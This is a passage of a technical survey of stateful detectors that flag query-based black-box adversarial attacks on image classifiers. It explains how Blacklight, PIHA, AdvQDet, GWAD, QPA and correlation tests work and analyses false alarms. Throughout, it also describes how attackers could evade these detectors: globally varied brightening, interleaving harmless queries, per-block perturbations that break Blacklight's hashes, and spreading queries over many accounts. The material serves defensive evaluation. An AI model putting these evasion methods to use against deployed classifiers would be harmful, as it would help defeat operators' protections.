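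To replace half of the stored hashes, the attacker would have to change about 76 values (25/0.33), spaced at least 20 places apart because neighbouring values share most of their windows. Changing only 2.5% of the picture can therefore prevent a match, if the changes are well placed. But the attacker does not know the salts, so they cannot tell which small changes will alter a quantised value or which windows Blacklight has stored.

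#### The probability of a match

Li and colleagues also give an upper bound on the probability that Blacklight matches two pictures. Let N be the number of windows in each picture and D the number of windows whose hashes differ between the two. With 50 stored hashes and a flag at 26 matches or more, the bound is

Q⁺(D) = Σ C(N − D, k) × C(D, 50 − k) / C(N, 50), summed over k from 26 to 50,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

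The formula describes a lottery. Imagine an urn with N balls, of which N − D are white, for windows that the two pictures share, and D are black, for windows that differ. Someone draws 50 balls without putting any back. Each term of the sum is the probability of drawing exactly k white balls, so the whole sum is the probability of drawing at least 26. For a CIFAR-10 picture, with N = 3,053, the formula gives these values:

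| Windows that differ | Average number of white balls | Upper bound on the probability of a match |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49.7 | practically 100% |
| 1,000 | 33.6 | 99% |
| 1,526 | 25.0 | 44% |
| 2,000 | 17.2 | under 1% |

The true probability can be lower because the formula assumes that both fingerprints contain the same shared windows. But a large new hash in one picture can push a shared hash out of that picture's fingerprint and not out of the other's. Li and colleagues found that the bound was close to the actual frequency of matches on CIFAR-10.

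The probability of a match drops steeply when about half the windows differ. Unrelated pictures differ in nearly all their windows, so they almost never match, while slight variations of one picture almost always match. Blacklight is therefore reliable as long as attack queries and ordinary queries fall on opposite sides of that drop.

### PIHA

Unlike a secure hash, a perceptual hash gives similar codes to pictures that look alike. Li and colleagues considered using one for Blacklight but decided against it. Such hashes are meant to recognise a picture even after substantial editing, so they also match different photographs of the same object. The one they tested, dhash, wrongly flagged more than 10% of a set of Flickr photographs and 67% of a set of video frames.

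Choi, Shin and Choi (2023), in *PIHA*, nevertheless built a detector around a perceptual hash of their own. Hooda and colleagues describe how it works:

1. **Blur.** PIHA blends each pixel slightly with its immediate neighbours.
2. **Keep only the hue.** It discards how strong and how bright each colour is, and keeps only its position on the colour wheel.
3. **Add up blocks.** It divides the picture into blocks of 7 × 7 pixels and adds up the 49 hue values in each.
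4. **Compare neighbouring blocks.** It records which of the surrounding blocks have larger sums and which have smaller ones. This is known as a local binary pattern.

Suppose one block has a sum of 50 and the eight blocks around it have sums of 60, 40, 55, 30, 70, 45, 52 and 48. Writing 1 for each larger sum and 0 for each smaller one gives the code 10101010. If noise changes every sum by less than 1, the code stays the same. PIHA compares the codes of two pictures by their Hamming distance, the number of places where they differ.

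These steps remove a weakness of Blacklight. Faint noise over the whole picture can push many scattered values into a different quantisation bin, and each changed value alters up to 20 windows. PIHA's blur and sums cancel much of this noise. Adding the same amount to a pixel's red, green and blue values also has no effect on PIHA, because it leaves the hue unchanged. However, the hue of a nearly grey pixel is unstable. Changing its red, green and blue values from 100, 100 and 101 to 101, 100 and 100 turns the hue from blue to red. The code is also coarse, because a CIFAR-10 picture fits only 16 complete blocks.

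Hooda and colleagues compared the two detectors on noisy copies of pictures. On TinyImages, the collection from which CIFAR-10 comes, PIHA could reach higher detection rates than Blacklight. On ImageNet, both did worse once the standard deviation of the noise exceeded 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. This experiment imitates only the part of an attack that estimates a gradient. But Blacklight did better when Wang and colleagues ran seven complete attacks on five datasets. An average of 5% succeeded against PIHA and 1% against Blacklight.

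### AdvQDet

Wang and colleagues wanted a detector that flags an attack after fewer queries, resists attackers who disguise their queries, and works on new kinds of pictures without retraining. They returned to the idea of a trained encoder, but started from CLIP, a large model that OpenAI had trained on pictures and their captions. They adapted it by prompt tuning, training 20 additional inputs to the encoder instead of retraining the whole network.

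The training again uses pairs. Wang and colleagues make two altered versions of each ImageNet picture and train the encoder to give them similar encodings. For versions i and j of the same picture, the loss is

ℓ(i, j) = −log [exp(sᵢⱼ/t) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ/t)],

where the sum runs over the pictures in the same training batch and t is a constant. The letter s stands for cosine similarity, which measures whether two encodings point in the same direction. It is 1 if they do and 0 if they are at right angles.

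The fraction in the brackets compares the similarity of the matching pair with all the similarities in the batch. Suppose t is 0.1 and the batch contains the matching version and two unrelated pictures, each with a similarity of 0.2. The loss is 0.002 if the matching version has a similarity of 0.9, and 0.55 if its similarity is 0.3. Training therefore pulls matching versions together and pushes other pictures away, as the contrastive loss of 2019 does, but it compares each picture with a whole batch at once.

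Wang and colleagues compute this loss twice and average the results. The first calculation uses the altered versions as they are, and the second uses them after PGD, a standard white-box attack, has changed them further by up to 8/255 per value. The encoder so also learns to recognise pictures that someone has changed to mislead it. The 2019 encoder was trained only on ordinary alterations such as rotation and random noise.

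AdvQDet encodes each query as 512 numbers and keeps the encodings from all users in one shared store. It flags a new query if the cosine similarity between its encoding and any stored encoding exceeds 0.95 for small images or 0.9 for larger ones. The encodings of 100 million queries take up about 191 gigabytes, or half that at lower precision.

In Wang and colleagues' tests, AdvQDet flagged 97% of attacks within three queries, compared with 49% for Blacklight and 32% for PIHA. Although they had tuned AdvQDet's encoder only on ImageNet, it also worked on CIFAR-10, traffic signs, flowers and pets. Faster detection often made no difference to the outcome, though. On CIFAR-10, Blacklight needed about seven queries to flag HopSkipJump and AdvQDet about three, and the attack never succeeded against either. Wang and colleagues also ran the older detectors with their published settings instead of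 adjusting all the detectors to the same false positive rate, so some of AdvQDet's advantage could come from a threshold that flags queries more readily.

### The assumption behind all four

The table compares the four designs as their authors set them up for CIFAR-10.

| Detector | Features | Measure of similarity | Earlier queries needed for a flag | Query store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 detector | 256 numbers from a trained encoder | Euclidean distance | 50, averaged | One per account |
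| Blacklight | 50 hashes of short windows | Number of shared hashes | 1 | Shared by all users |
| PIHA | Pattern of hues across blocks | Hamming distance | 1 | Shared by all users |
| AdvQDet | 512 numbers from a tuned CLIP encoder | Cosine similarity | 1 | Shared by all users |

All of these detectors rely on the assumption that an attack must send near-duplicates, as judged by the detector's measure of similarity. Two pictures can be near-duplicates by one measure but not by another. The next table shows three ways to change a CIFAR-10 picture and how many hashes the changed picture would share with the original in Blacklight, based on the window calculation above.

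| Change | Euclidean distance | Shared hashes, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Brighten every value by 2 out of 255 | 0.43 | about 19 |
| Change one value by 0.9 | 0.90 | almost 50 |
| Change every value in a 7 × 7 square by 0.1 | 1.21 | about 45 |

The brightened picture is the closest of the three to the original by Euclidean distance, but it is the only one that Blacklight would usually fail to flag, because the change affects every part of the picture. About 5% of its values move to another quantisation bin, which alters roughly 62% of the 20-value windows. The 7 × 7 square changes the values it covers by more, but it affects only about 280 of the 3,053 windows. PIHA would still match the brightened picture, because brightening leaves the hues unchanged.

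This helps explain how a detector can detect an attack its designers did not have in mind. The Square attack's queries lie much farther apart than those of NES, but successive ones differ in only one block, so Blacklight still finds most of their windows unchanged. To exploit the weakness to brightening, an attacker would have to change the brightness of each query by a different amount, because equally brightened queries would still match one another.

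The number of neighbours also affects which queries a detector flags. Chen and colleagues describe a score-based attack that sends its queries in close pairs, with each pair far from the others. The attacker uses the difference between the two outputs to estimate what the classifier would return for a picture that the service never receives. This attack succeeded against their detector, which averages over 50 neighbours, so a single close one barely changes the result. A detector that needs only one match could catch each pair, but it may also flag a customer who uploads the same photograph twice.

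It is less certain that attackers have to send near-duplicates, since the perturbation budget alone does not force them to. In the final version of the Blacklight paper, Li and colleagues argue that an attacker must improve a picture step by step, which inevitably produces some very similar queries. An experiment by Hooda and colleagues partly supports this argument for attacks that estimate gradients. When they increased the noise between queries, the detectors missed more of them, but the estimated gradients became less useful to the attacker. The experiment does not show that every possible attack faces this trade-off. Li and colleagues call Blacklight "not future-proof", because an attack that avoided similar queries would evade it.

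## Detecting regular steps and responses across a sequence

A similarity detector compares a new query with earlier ones individually, so an attacker can evade it by making every query just different enough from all the others. An honest customer who uploads near-duplicates can also trigger it. Other detectors look for patterns that appear only over many queries. They examine the angles between successive changes to the image, how related queries branch from one another, how the class probabilities rise and fall, or how often queries are near the decision boundary.

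### Angles between successive changes

Park and colleagues built GWAD (Gradient Watch Adversarial Detection), an update-pattern detector, which examines the changes from one query to the next. From three consecutive queries, x₁, x₂ and x₃, it computes two changes, δ₁ = x₂ − x₁ and δ₂ = x₃ − x₂, and then the cosine of the angle between them:

cos θ = (δ₁ · δ₂) / (‖δ₁‖ ‖δ₂‖).

The cosine similarity of two changes, δ₁ and δ₂, is their dot product (the sum of the products of matching values) divided by the product of their lengths. AdvQDet uses the same measure to compare encodings. The cosine is −1 if the second change reverses the first. Making every change ten times larger leaves the cosine the same, so an attacker cannot hide this pattern just by spacing the queries more widely.

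Attacks produce recognisable cosines because the cosine between random noise patterns is predictable in pictures with many values. If two noise patterns are independent, the positive and negative products in their dot product nearly cancel, so the patterns are almost at right angles. They also have almost the same length. Park and colleagues' bound puts the cosine between two patterns of d random values, each 1 or −1, within √((2 ln d)/d) of zero with a probability of at least 1 − 2/d. For a CIFAR-10 picture, where d = 3,072, the cosine is within about 0.072 of zero more than 99.9% of the time.

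To estimate a direction, HopSkipJump sends independent noisy copies of one picture: x + u₁, x + u₂, x + u₃ and so on. Let r be the length of each noise pattern. The picture x cancels out of the changes, which are u₂ − u₁ and u₃ − u₂. Their dot product is

u₂ · u₃ − u₂ · u₂ − u₁ · u₃ + u₁ · u₂ ≈ −r²,

because the product of two different patterns is close to zero. Each change has length √2 r, by Pythagoras's theorem. The cosine is therefore −r²/(2r²) = −1/2, which corresponds to 120°. The three queries are the corners of an equilateral triangle, and anyone walking round such a triangle turns by 120° at each corner.

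NES sends its noise in opposite pairs: x + u₁, x − u₁, x + u₂, x − u₂. The first two changes between queries are −2u₁ and u₁ + u₂. If each noise vector has length r, the dot product of these changes is about −2r² and their lengths are 2r and about √2 r, so the cosine is about −1/√2, or −0.707 (an angle of 135°). The second, third and fourth queries give the same value. This signature depends on the order of the queries, so an attacker who sent all the plus copies before the minus copies would produce about −1/2 instead.

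The cosine between two successive steps along a straight line is 1 or −1. If HopSkipJump's line search tries blends with 50%, 75% and 87.5% of the original picture, both changes point the same way and the cosine is 1. If the third blend has 62.5% instead, the search turns back and the cosine is −1. SimBA changes a different pixel or pattern each time, so the cosine between two successful changes in a row is 0. When raising a pixel fails and the attacker lowers it instead, the cosine is usually −1.

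These values match the main peaks that Park and colleagues measured: −0.7071 for NES, −0.5 and ±1 for HopSkipJump, and 0 and −1 for SimBA.

### Why the average cosine is not enough

The changes between successive unrelated, harmless pictures also have an average cosine near −1/2. Suppose customers send pictures drawn independently from the same collection, and let v be the average squared distance of a picture from the collection's mean picture. The algebra is the same as for HopSkipJump, with the mean picture in place of x. The dot product of two successive changes averages −v and the squared length of each change averages 2v, which again suggests a cosine of about −1/2. Park and colleagues measured an average of −0.494 on CIFAR-10.

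The cosine varies much more for harmless photographs than for HopSkipJump's noisy copies. One reason is that photographs lie at different distances from the mean picture. If three photographs' differences from the mean are at right angles to each other, the cosine is −0.8 when the middle photograph is twice as far from the mean as the other two, and −0.2 when it is half as far. Photographs also differ in broad features such as overall brightness, so their differences from the mean are often far from right angles. Park and colleagues measured a variance of 0.148 for harmless CIFAR-10 pictures, which is a standard deviation of 0.385. The derivation above implies a standard deviation of only about 0.011 for HopSkipJump's noisy copies.

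Among 256 cosines from such copies, about 238 should lie within 0.02 of −1/2. If the harmless cosines followed a bell curve with the measured mean and variance, only about 11 of 256 would. A detector that used the average could not tell the two sets of cosines apart, but a histogram separates them easily.

GWAD therefore sorts the latest 256 cosines into 201 bins, 200 of them 0.01 wide and one for values of exactly 1. It rescales the counts so that the fullest bin has the value 1 and the emptiest 0. A six-layer neural network then classifies the histogram as harmless or as one of six attacks. Simpler classifiers also recognised the attacks from these histograms in 84% to 100% of cases on ImageNet, so the network probably matters less than the choice of feature.

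To train the network, Park and colleagues ran each attack on ten CIFAR-10 images and took 150 histograms from each run. For the harmless class, they used no real queries but drew cosines from four normal distributions, with means of 0 or −0.5 and variances of 0.14 or 0.25. The network therefore learned to treat a broad spread of cosines as harmless, which suits a stream of unrelated photographs. But a fixed camera pointed at an empty room sends the same scene with new sensor noise in each frame, and by the derivation above its cosines should cluster at −0.5, as HopSkipJump's do.

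The angles depend little on what the pictures show, so a detector trained on one set of images can work on another. GWAD trained on CIFAR-10 classified 97.32% of ImageNet histograms correctly. However, it often confuses attacks that produce similar cosines. On CIFAR-10 it flagged all of SimBA's queries as hostile but attributed only 5.6% of them to SimBA. An operator who only needs to know whether an attack is under way can ignore such mistakes and can also use a shorter window. With 16 queries instead of 256, GWAD detected 99.4% of Sign-Flip histograms but named the attack correctly only 85.1% of the time.

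GWAD also flags queries that similarity detectors miss. In Park and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, it flagged 99.98% of the Boundary Attack's queries, compared with 23.96% for Blacklight and 38.08% for PIHA. The Boundary Attack was one of the six attacks in GWAD's training data.

#### Breaking up the sequence

The cosines depend on which queries are adjacent, so unrelated pictures between attack queries disturb them. Park and colleagues tested this by inserting harmless pictures into attacks. GWAD detected every attack with up to 1.5 harmless pictures per attack query, and about 80% of those with two. It detected almost none with 100 harmless pictures for every ten attack queries. At that ratio, only 8 of every 110 cosines come from three attack queries in a row. Ordinary traffic from other customers could have the same effect if a service analysed all its queries as one sequence.

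To fix this, Park and colleagues added a filter that reduces each image to a 32 × 32 edge map and passes the image to GWAD only if the map resembles one of the last 100. Detection then rose above 99%, even at the ten-to-one ratio. But the combined system again relies on attack queries resembling one another, at least in their edges.

Attackers can also make their noise less regular, but this makes their searches less reliable. When Park and colleagues shifted the noise by a varying amount, up to 30% of the picture's range of values, HopSkipJump's success rate fell to 61.54% and NES's to 10.2%. GWAD still detected every attack with shifts of up to 24%. Chen and colleagues saw a similar effect when they randomly changed the brightness of the Boundary Attack's queries. The attack estimated the shape of the boundary wrongly and shortened its steps too much.

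Gradient estimation produces GWAD's clearest signal because it requires sending many noisy copies of one image. Line searches and one-pixel changes also produce regular angles. A transfer attack that sends only the finished picture produces no angle.

### Graphs of related queries

Li and colleagues, a different team from Blacklight's designers, still measure similarity but judge whole groups of queries. Their detector, Query Provenance Analysis (QPA), works in four steps:

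1. **Link.** QPA links each new query to the most similar earlier one. For colour pictures, it measures similarity as the share of PIHA's hash values that two pictures have in common. It adds no link if the similarity is below a threshold based on known harmless pictures.
2. **Score.** The links join queries into graphs. QPA adds up the similarities along all the links in each graph.
3. **Find outliers.** A statistical test picks out graphs with unusually high scores.
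4. **Check the shape.** A neural network for graphs judges whether a suspicious graph looks like those that attacks produce.

Li and colleagues chose the sum in step 2 because an average would ignore the size of the graph. Suppose a customer uploads the same photograph twice, and the copies have a similarity of 0.95. The customer's graph has one link and a score of 0.95. An attacker sends 40 queries and disguises them well enough to keep each link at 0.5. The attacker's graph has 39 links and a score of 19.5. An average would give the customer 0.95 and the attacker 0.5, so the customer would look more suspicious.

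The test in step 3 is Grubbs's test, which measures how many standard deviations the highest score lies above the mean. If 19 graphs score 1 and the attacker's scores 19.5, the attacker's score is 4.25 standard deviations above the mean. That exceeds 2.88, the critical value for 20 graphs at QPA's 1% significance level, so the test marks the graph as an outlier. (The paper prints this comparison the wrong way round.) QPA then repeats the test on the remaining graphs until it finds no more outliers.

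This test can miss attacks that happen at the same time. If five of the 20 graphs scored 19.5, each would be only 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, and the test would flag none of them. The problem shrinks when harmless graphs far outnumber hostile ones. Li and colleagues mixed four attacks on different pictures into traffic that was 99% harmless, and QPA still flagged 94% of the attack queries.

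Step 4 relies on a pattern that Li and colleagues call "spread and advance". The noisy copies sent in each round of gradient estimation form a cluster in the graph, and each move to a better picture starts a new one. Harmless queries mostly stay unlinked or form scattered groups. In one comparison, 84% of them had no links. The shape check matters because chance resemblances can also produce high scores. Without it, only 37% of the queries that QPA flagged in tests with HopSkipJump belonged to attacks.

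QPA adds up weak evidence across queries, so it can catch an attack even when each query looks acceptable on its own. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues ran a version of NES that learned from rejected queries how to avoid resembling earlier ones too closely. It succeeded against Blacklight after 3,075 queries and against PIHA after 2,839. Against QPA, every query stayed below the ordinary similarity threshold, but the graph's score kept rising. The attack failed after 614 queries because it could find no further step that QPA would accept.

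All query-based families can produce such graphs, since the links require only some resemblance between queries. Gradient estimation should give clusters, while a random search that keeps most of its changes should give something closer to a chain. Li and colleagues trained the shape check on five sequences from each attack they tested, so the training data included both kinds. On ImageNet, QPA flagged 99% of the Boundary Attack's queries, compared with 3% for Blacklight and 35% for PIHA. But it examines only graphs with about 15 queries or more, so it misses attacks that succeed within ten queries and transfer attacks that send one picture.

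### Correlation between successive probabilities

Lee and colleagues also group similar queries, but then examine the classifier's outputs. They reason that an attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the class probabilities should follow a pattern over time. When an ordinary customer submits similar pictures, the probabilities should vary without a pattern.

Lee and colleagues' grouping phase is a looser version of Blacklight, with quantisation steps of 80 instead of 50 and some random rounding. They added the randomness to address a weakness they found in Blacklight. An attacker can pick one random value in every block of 20 and raise or lower it by a full quantisation step. On a CIFAR-10 picture, this changes about 150 values, a Euclidean distance of 2.4, and alters most of Blacklight's windows. They evaded Blacklight by adding such changes to the Boundary Attack.

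Once a group contains at least 15 queries, the detector takes the class that the classifier gave to the first one and lists that class's probability for every query in the group. It then applies the Ljung–Box test, a standard test for correlation over time:

Q = n(n + 2) Σₖ ρₖ²/(n − k),

where n is the number of queries and ρₖ is the correlation between the list and a copy of itself shifted by k places. The detector flags the group if independent values would produce so large a Q less than 2.5% of the time.

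If the probability of "dog" falls by the same amount with each of 15 queries, ρ₁ is 0.8, and Q is 11.7 when the test uses only a shift of one place. Independent values would produce a Q this large less than 0.1% of the time, so the detector flags the group. The same 15 probabilities in random order would usually pass. Q is even larger if the probability switches between high and low with every query, because ρ₁ is then about −0.93 and the formula squares the correlations.

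The test therefore suits score-based random search, in which the probability of the original class gradually falls, and boundary following, in which it may rise and fall regularly. It is less suited to gradient estimation. Lee and colleagues used noisy copies of one picture as an example of harmless traffic, and their detector flagged none of the sequences. But HopSkipJump also sends noisy copies of one picture when it estimates a direction. Their probabilities vary independently around one value, so there is no pattern to detect until the attacker moves to another picture.

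Lee and colleagues detected HopSkipJump, but they used only the first 50 queries of each attack. These probably included the initial line search, in which the probabilities change in a regular way. The result is therefore little evidence of whether the test can detect the later rounds, in which most queries are noisy copies. Lee and colleagues did not test NES. In its score-based form, the two copies in each pair should move the probability in opposite directions, giving a ρ₁ of about −1/2. The test should detect this pattern in a long enough group, but not in label-only NES, whose copies are independent.

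GWAD and this test can therefore give different results on the same queries. Independent noisy copies of one picture produce a sharp peak at −1/2 in GWAD, whoever sends them, but the Ljung–Box test finds no correlation. When a camera films an approaching car, the probability of "car" may rise steadily, which the Ljung–Box test could wrongly flag as an attack.

### Closeness to the decision boundary

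Lee and colleagues also describe an earlier method, Boundary Detection, which flags an account if many of its queries lie close to the decision boundary. A query counts as close if the classifier's two highest probabilities for it are nearly equal.

Label-only attackers have to send queries near the decision boundary, because small changes alter the label only there. Score-based attackers can learn from pictures anywhere, but Aithal and Li (2022) point out in *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks* that these attackers still have to cross the boundary to change the label.

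*Closing the Gap* (Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues, 2023) uses a related measure, the classifier's confidence, which is the highest probability it assigns to any class. On the boundary between two classes, both have the same probability, and since all the probabilities add up to 1, neither can exceed 1/2. Most ordinary pictures receive a confidence above 1/2, because training rewards the classifier for giving the correct label a probability close to 1.

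A near-tie and low confidence are different conditions, though, as these invented outputs from a classifier with 1,000 classes show:

| Highest probability | Second highest | Near-tie? | Confidence below 0.3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.01 | no | no |
| 0.48 | 0.47 | yes | no |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | no | yes |

The second picture lies almost on the boundary but would pass a confidence threshold of 0.3, which Aithal and Li recommend for ImageNet. The third would fail the threshold although no other class has a probability close to that of the top class. Neural networks' confidence scores also tend to be too high, so Zimmer and colleagues rescale the probabilities to match the classifier's actual accuracy before applying a threshold.

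Aithal and Li add random noise to the classifier's outputs whenever its confidence is low, and Zimmer and colleagues switch on a defence such as random noise in the input. Neither team counts suspicious queries, but Aithal and Li's experiments show how much attackers depend on low-confidence queries. On ImageNet, the success rate of targeted score-based NES fell from 100% to 69% with a threshold of 0.1 and to 8% with 0.3. SimBA was harder to stop on CIFAR-10, where it still succeeded 15% of the time with a threshold of 0.7.

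An attack can depend on boundary queries but send too few of them to stand out in a count. Boundary-following attacks produce a strong signal, but score-based attacks that start from the original picture usually produce little signal until the end. Lee and colleagues object that a detector that counts boundary queries may react too late, because an attacker near the boundary is already close to success and can continue from another account or on a substitute model.

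The finished adversarial example need not stay near the boundary either. *ADDMU* (2022) examined two detectors for text classifiers that judge each input alone. They mostly caught adversarial examples with a small gap between the two highest probabilities, and often missed those with a large gap. An attacker can produce large-gap examples by continuing the search until the wrong label reaches a chosen probability. If the attacker searches by querying the target, the operator may still detect the attack from the sequence of queries. If the attacker searches on a substitute model and the target also gives the wrong label a high probability, the operator sees neither a suspicious sequence nor a small gap.

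## False alarms, multiple accounts and the response to a flag

Every detector described so far turns a query, or a group of queries, into a number and compares it with a threshold. Some attack queries score much like harmless ones, so a threshold that catches more attacks also flags more honest customers. Lee and colleagues measured this trade-off for their test of correlation between successive class probabilities. They used sequences of 15 queries, some from the Square attack and others of randomly chosen pictures. Their detector stops attributing a correlation to chance when the probability of it arising by chance falls below the threshold.

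| Threshold | Attack sequences flagged | Harmless sequences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 17% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 52% | 0% |
| 0.015 | 73% | 0% |
| 0.02 | 98% | 1% |
| 0.025 | 100% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 100% | 5% |

Above 0.025, a higher threshold only adds false alarms. Lee and colleagues could find this point because they had examples of the attack.

A looser threshold may also help against one attack but not another. When Li and colleagues lowered Blacklight's threshold from 25 matching hashes to 15, the false positive rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.0% to 0.74%. The change didn't improve detection of attacks with the usual perturbation budget, because Blacklight already detected all of them. With a budget four times as large, the attack detection rate rose from 40% to 95% for the Boundary Attack but stayed at 40% for HopSkipJump.

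Operators rarely have samples of future attacks, but they have plenty of harmless pictures. Designers therefore often choose a false positive rate first and accept the detection rate that results. Chen and colleagues chose 0.1%. They note that some earlier research on detecting adversarial examples accepted about 5%, and that a real service might need a rate below 0.1%. Li and colleagues suggest using the classifier's training data to set Blacklight's threshold, which works only if customers upload pictures like those in the training data.

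### Why most flags can be false

Suppose a service receives a million harmless queries a day and its detector has a false positive rate of 0.1%. The detector then raises 1,000 false flags a day. If 100 attack queries also arrive that day and the detector catches 98 of them, only about 9% of the 1,098 flags are correct.

Catching the two attack queries that the detector misses would barely change the share of flags that are correct. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would raise it to 49%, since only 100 false flags would remain. The share also depends on how many attack queries arrive. With 10,000 attack queries and the original false positive rate, the detector would flag 9,800 of them, and 91% of flags would be correct. An operator who doesn't know how common attacks are therefore can't tell how likely a flag is to be correct.

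False alarms also add up for each customer. If each harmless query has an independent 0.1% chance of causing one, a customer who sends 100 has a 9.5% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). False alarms are unlikely to be independent in practice, because a customer who sends near-identical frames from a security camera may set off the detector repeatedly, while one who sends varied photographs may never do so.

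### The formal trade-off

In *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda and colleagues derive an upper limit on the detection rate of a similarity detector. They make three assumptions:

- The attacker adds random noise δ to an ordinary picture, as in gradient estimation. The noise in each value follows a bell curve with standard deviation β.
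- The detector flags a query if its features lie within a distance τ of the features of an earlier query.
- The feature extractor H stretches or shrinks distances only within fixed limits, so that K_L‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖H(x₁) − H(x₂)‖ ≤ K_U‖x₁ − x₂‖ for any two pictures.

Here the false positive rate, α, is the probability that the features of two ordinary pictures lie within τ of each other. Let M be the average distance between two ordinary pictures. The argument has three steps:

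1. If the detector flags a noisy copy, the noise has a length of at most τ/K_L. A larger τ therefore allows more detections.
2. The detector always matches two ordinary pictures that are no more than τ/K_U apart. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can far exceed its average, at least a share 1 − MK_U/τ of all pairs are that close. The false positive rate can be no lower than this share, so τ can be at most K_U M/(1 − α).
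3. Combining the two gives

detection rate ≤ P[‖δ‖ ≤ (K_U/K_L) × M/(1 − α)].

A customer's camera might send frames the size of CIFAR-10 pictures, with an average distance of 0.5 between them. An attacker adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, which has a length of about 0.01 × √3,072, or 0.55. If the detector compares the pictures directly, K_U/K_L = 1. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the right-hand side is then the probability that the noise is shorter than 0.5005, which is practically zero. Catching half of the noisy copies would require a false positive rate of about 10%.

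The limit is much less restrictive on varied photographs. Chen and colleagues' nearest-neighbour distances imply that M is above 5 for CIFAR-10. For the same noise, the formula then allows a detection rate of practically 100% even with no false positives, and it rules out high detection rates only once β is well above 0.01. The false positive rate α also has little effect on the limit at the rates operators consider. Raising it from 0.1% to 1% increases the permitted noise length by less than 1%, so the theorem does not show how many more attacks an operator misses by choosing 0.1% instead of 1%. Measuring that requires experiments such as those of Hooda and colleagues, who varied the thresholds of Blacklight and PIHA and compared up to a million pictures.

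#### Choosing a feature extractor

A larger ratio K_U/K_L raises the limit on how good a detector can be. If the ratio is 1, the extractor rescales all distances equally, and the detector can separate attacks from ordinary traffic no better than pixel distances can. A useful extractor has a large ratio because it shrinks the kinds of change that attackers make and enlarges the differences between unrelated pictures. But a large ratio does not guarantee a good detector, because an extractor that did the opposite could have the same ratio and would be useless.

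Hooda and colleagues estimated the ratio from 10,000 pairs of pictures and noisy copies. Relative to pixel distances, PIHA's feature distances varied more than Blacklight's, which suggests a larger ratio, and PIHA also detected more of the noisy copies. However, the theorem does not strictly apply to either detector. Both can give two different pictures identical features, which makes K_L zero, so the theorem sets no limit. The estimate also doesn't measure how far apart each extractor places unrelated photographs. An operator choosing between extractors would learn more by measuring the feature distances between an attack's successive queries and those between customers' own pictures, then checking how much the two distributions overlap.

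#### The effect of a larger store

Hooda and colleagues' false positive rate is for a single pair of pictures, but a detector compares each query with every picture in its store. If a chance match has probability p for each pair and the store holds n pictures, a harmless query matches at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a million stored pictures, keeping this probability below 0.1% requires a p of about one in a billion.

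Testing a detector with a small store of past queries can understate its false-alarm rate with a large one, because each new picture has fewer earlier pictures to match. In a stream of 10,000 pictures, the detector compares each new picture with 5,000 earlier ones on average. With a store of a million, it makes 200 times as many comparisons. The false-alarm rate need not rise 200-fold, because a few kinds of picture, such as those with plain black backgrounds, may cause most of the matches.

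### False alarms on similar pictures

Park and colleagues measured the share of harmless queries that three detectors flagged. The queries included road scenes from a camera on a moving car, night scenes from infrared cameras on aircraft, and pictures of heads from films.

| Harmless queries | Blacklight | PIHA | GWAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, shuffled | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, shuffled | 0.16% | 0.14% | 0.03% |
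| Road scenes | 2.17% | 1.43% | 0.00% |
| Aerial scenes | 16.92% | not applicable | 1.29% |
| Heads, low similarity | 2.97% | 4.55% | 0.00% |
| Heads, medium similarity | 0.71% | 2.25% | 0.00% |
| Heads, consecutive film frames | 25.47% | 26.19% | 17.99% |

PIHA cannot process the aerial scenes because they are grey and it uses only hue. GWAD, which examines the angles between successive changes, did better on every set where any detector raised a false alarm, but it still flagged more than a sixth of the consecutive film frames. At that rate, a camera sending one frame a second would trigger about 15,500 false flags a day. The road and aerial cameras were moving, so those results are weak evidence of how the detectors would perform with a fixed camera, whose frames may differ mainly by random noise.

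Lee and colleagues tested whole sequences of 50 queries, 100 of each kind. Their "tuned" version of Blacklight uses the settings that gave the highest overall accuracy.

| Sequences flagged out of 100 | Blacklight | Blacklight, tuned | Lee and colleagues' detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 53 | 100 |
| Random pictures, CIFAR-10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy copies of one picture, CIFAR-10 | 97 | 0 | 0 |
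| Camera stills, CIFAR-10 test | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Attacks, ImageNet | 100 | 41 | 100 |
| Random pictures, ImageNet | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy copies of one picture, ImageNet | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Camera stills, ImageNet test | 96 | 0 | 0 |

Tuning removed Blacklight's false alarms but also about half of its detections. Lee and colleagues' detector, which also checks the class probabilities, made no mistakes on these sequences. But the test included 300 harmless sequences, so the detector's actual false-alarm rate could be up to about 1%.

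These figures look much worse for Blacklight than Park and colleagues' do, partly because they are measured per sequence instead of per query. A detector that has a 2% chance of flagging each harmless query, independently of the others, would flag at least one query in 64% of sequences of 50 such queries.

In another experiment, Lee and colleagues mixed attack queries with ordinary pictures and camera stills. They report a "false positive rate" of 31% for Blacklight on CIFAR-10 and 42% on ImageNet, compared with 0% and 6% for their own detector. They use the term to mean the share of flagged queries that were harmless, so the rate depends on how many attack queries are in the mix. By this definition, the detector in the example with a million queries would have a rate of 91%, although it flags only 0.1% of harmless queries.

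### One store per account or one for everyone

If each account has its own query store, as in Chen and colleagues' design, an attacker can evade detection by spreading queries over many accounts. Their detector needs 50 earlier queries for comparison, so an attacker who opened a new account after every 50 queries could complete an average Boundary Attack with 295 accounts and never be flagged. An attacker who instead waited for each ban would lose 288 accounts, so either way the detector adds roughly the cost of 300 accounts to the attack.

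A separate store of past queries for each account would protect better if a single similar query triggered a flag. An attacker would then get little more than one useful answer from each account, but honest customers who submit the same picture more than once would also trigger flags.

If a detector compares each query with earlier queries from all users, as Blacklight does, opening more accounts does not help an attacker. However, two customers who upload the same news photograph can also match each other. Tests on shuffled benchmark pictures give little idea of how often this would happen, because a benchmark rarely contains the same picture twice.

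#### What a shared store reveals

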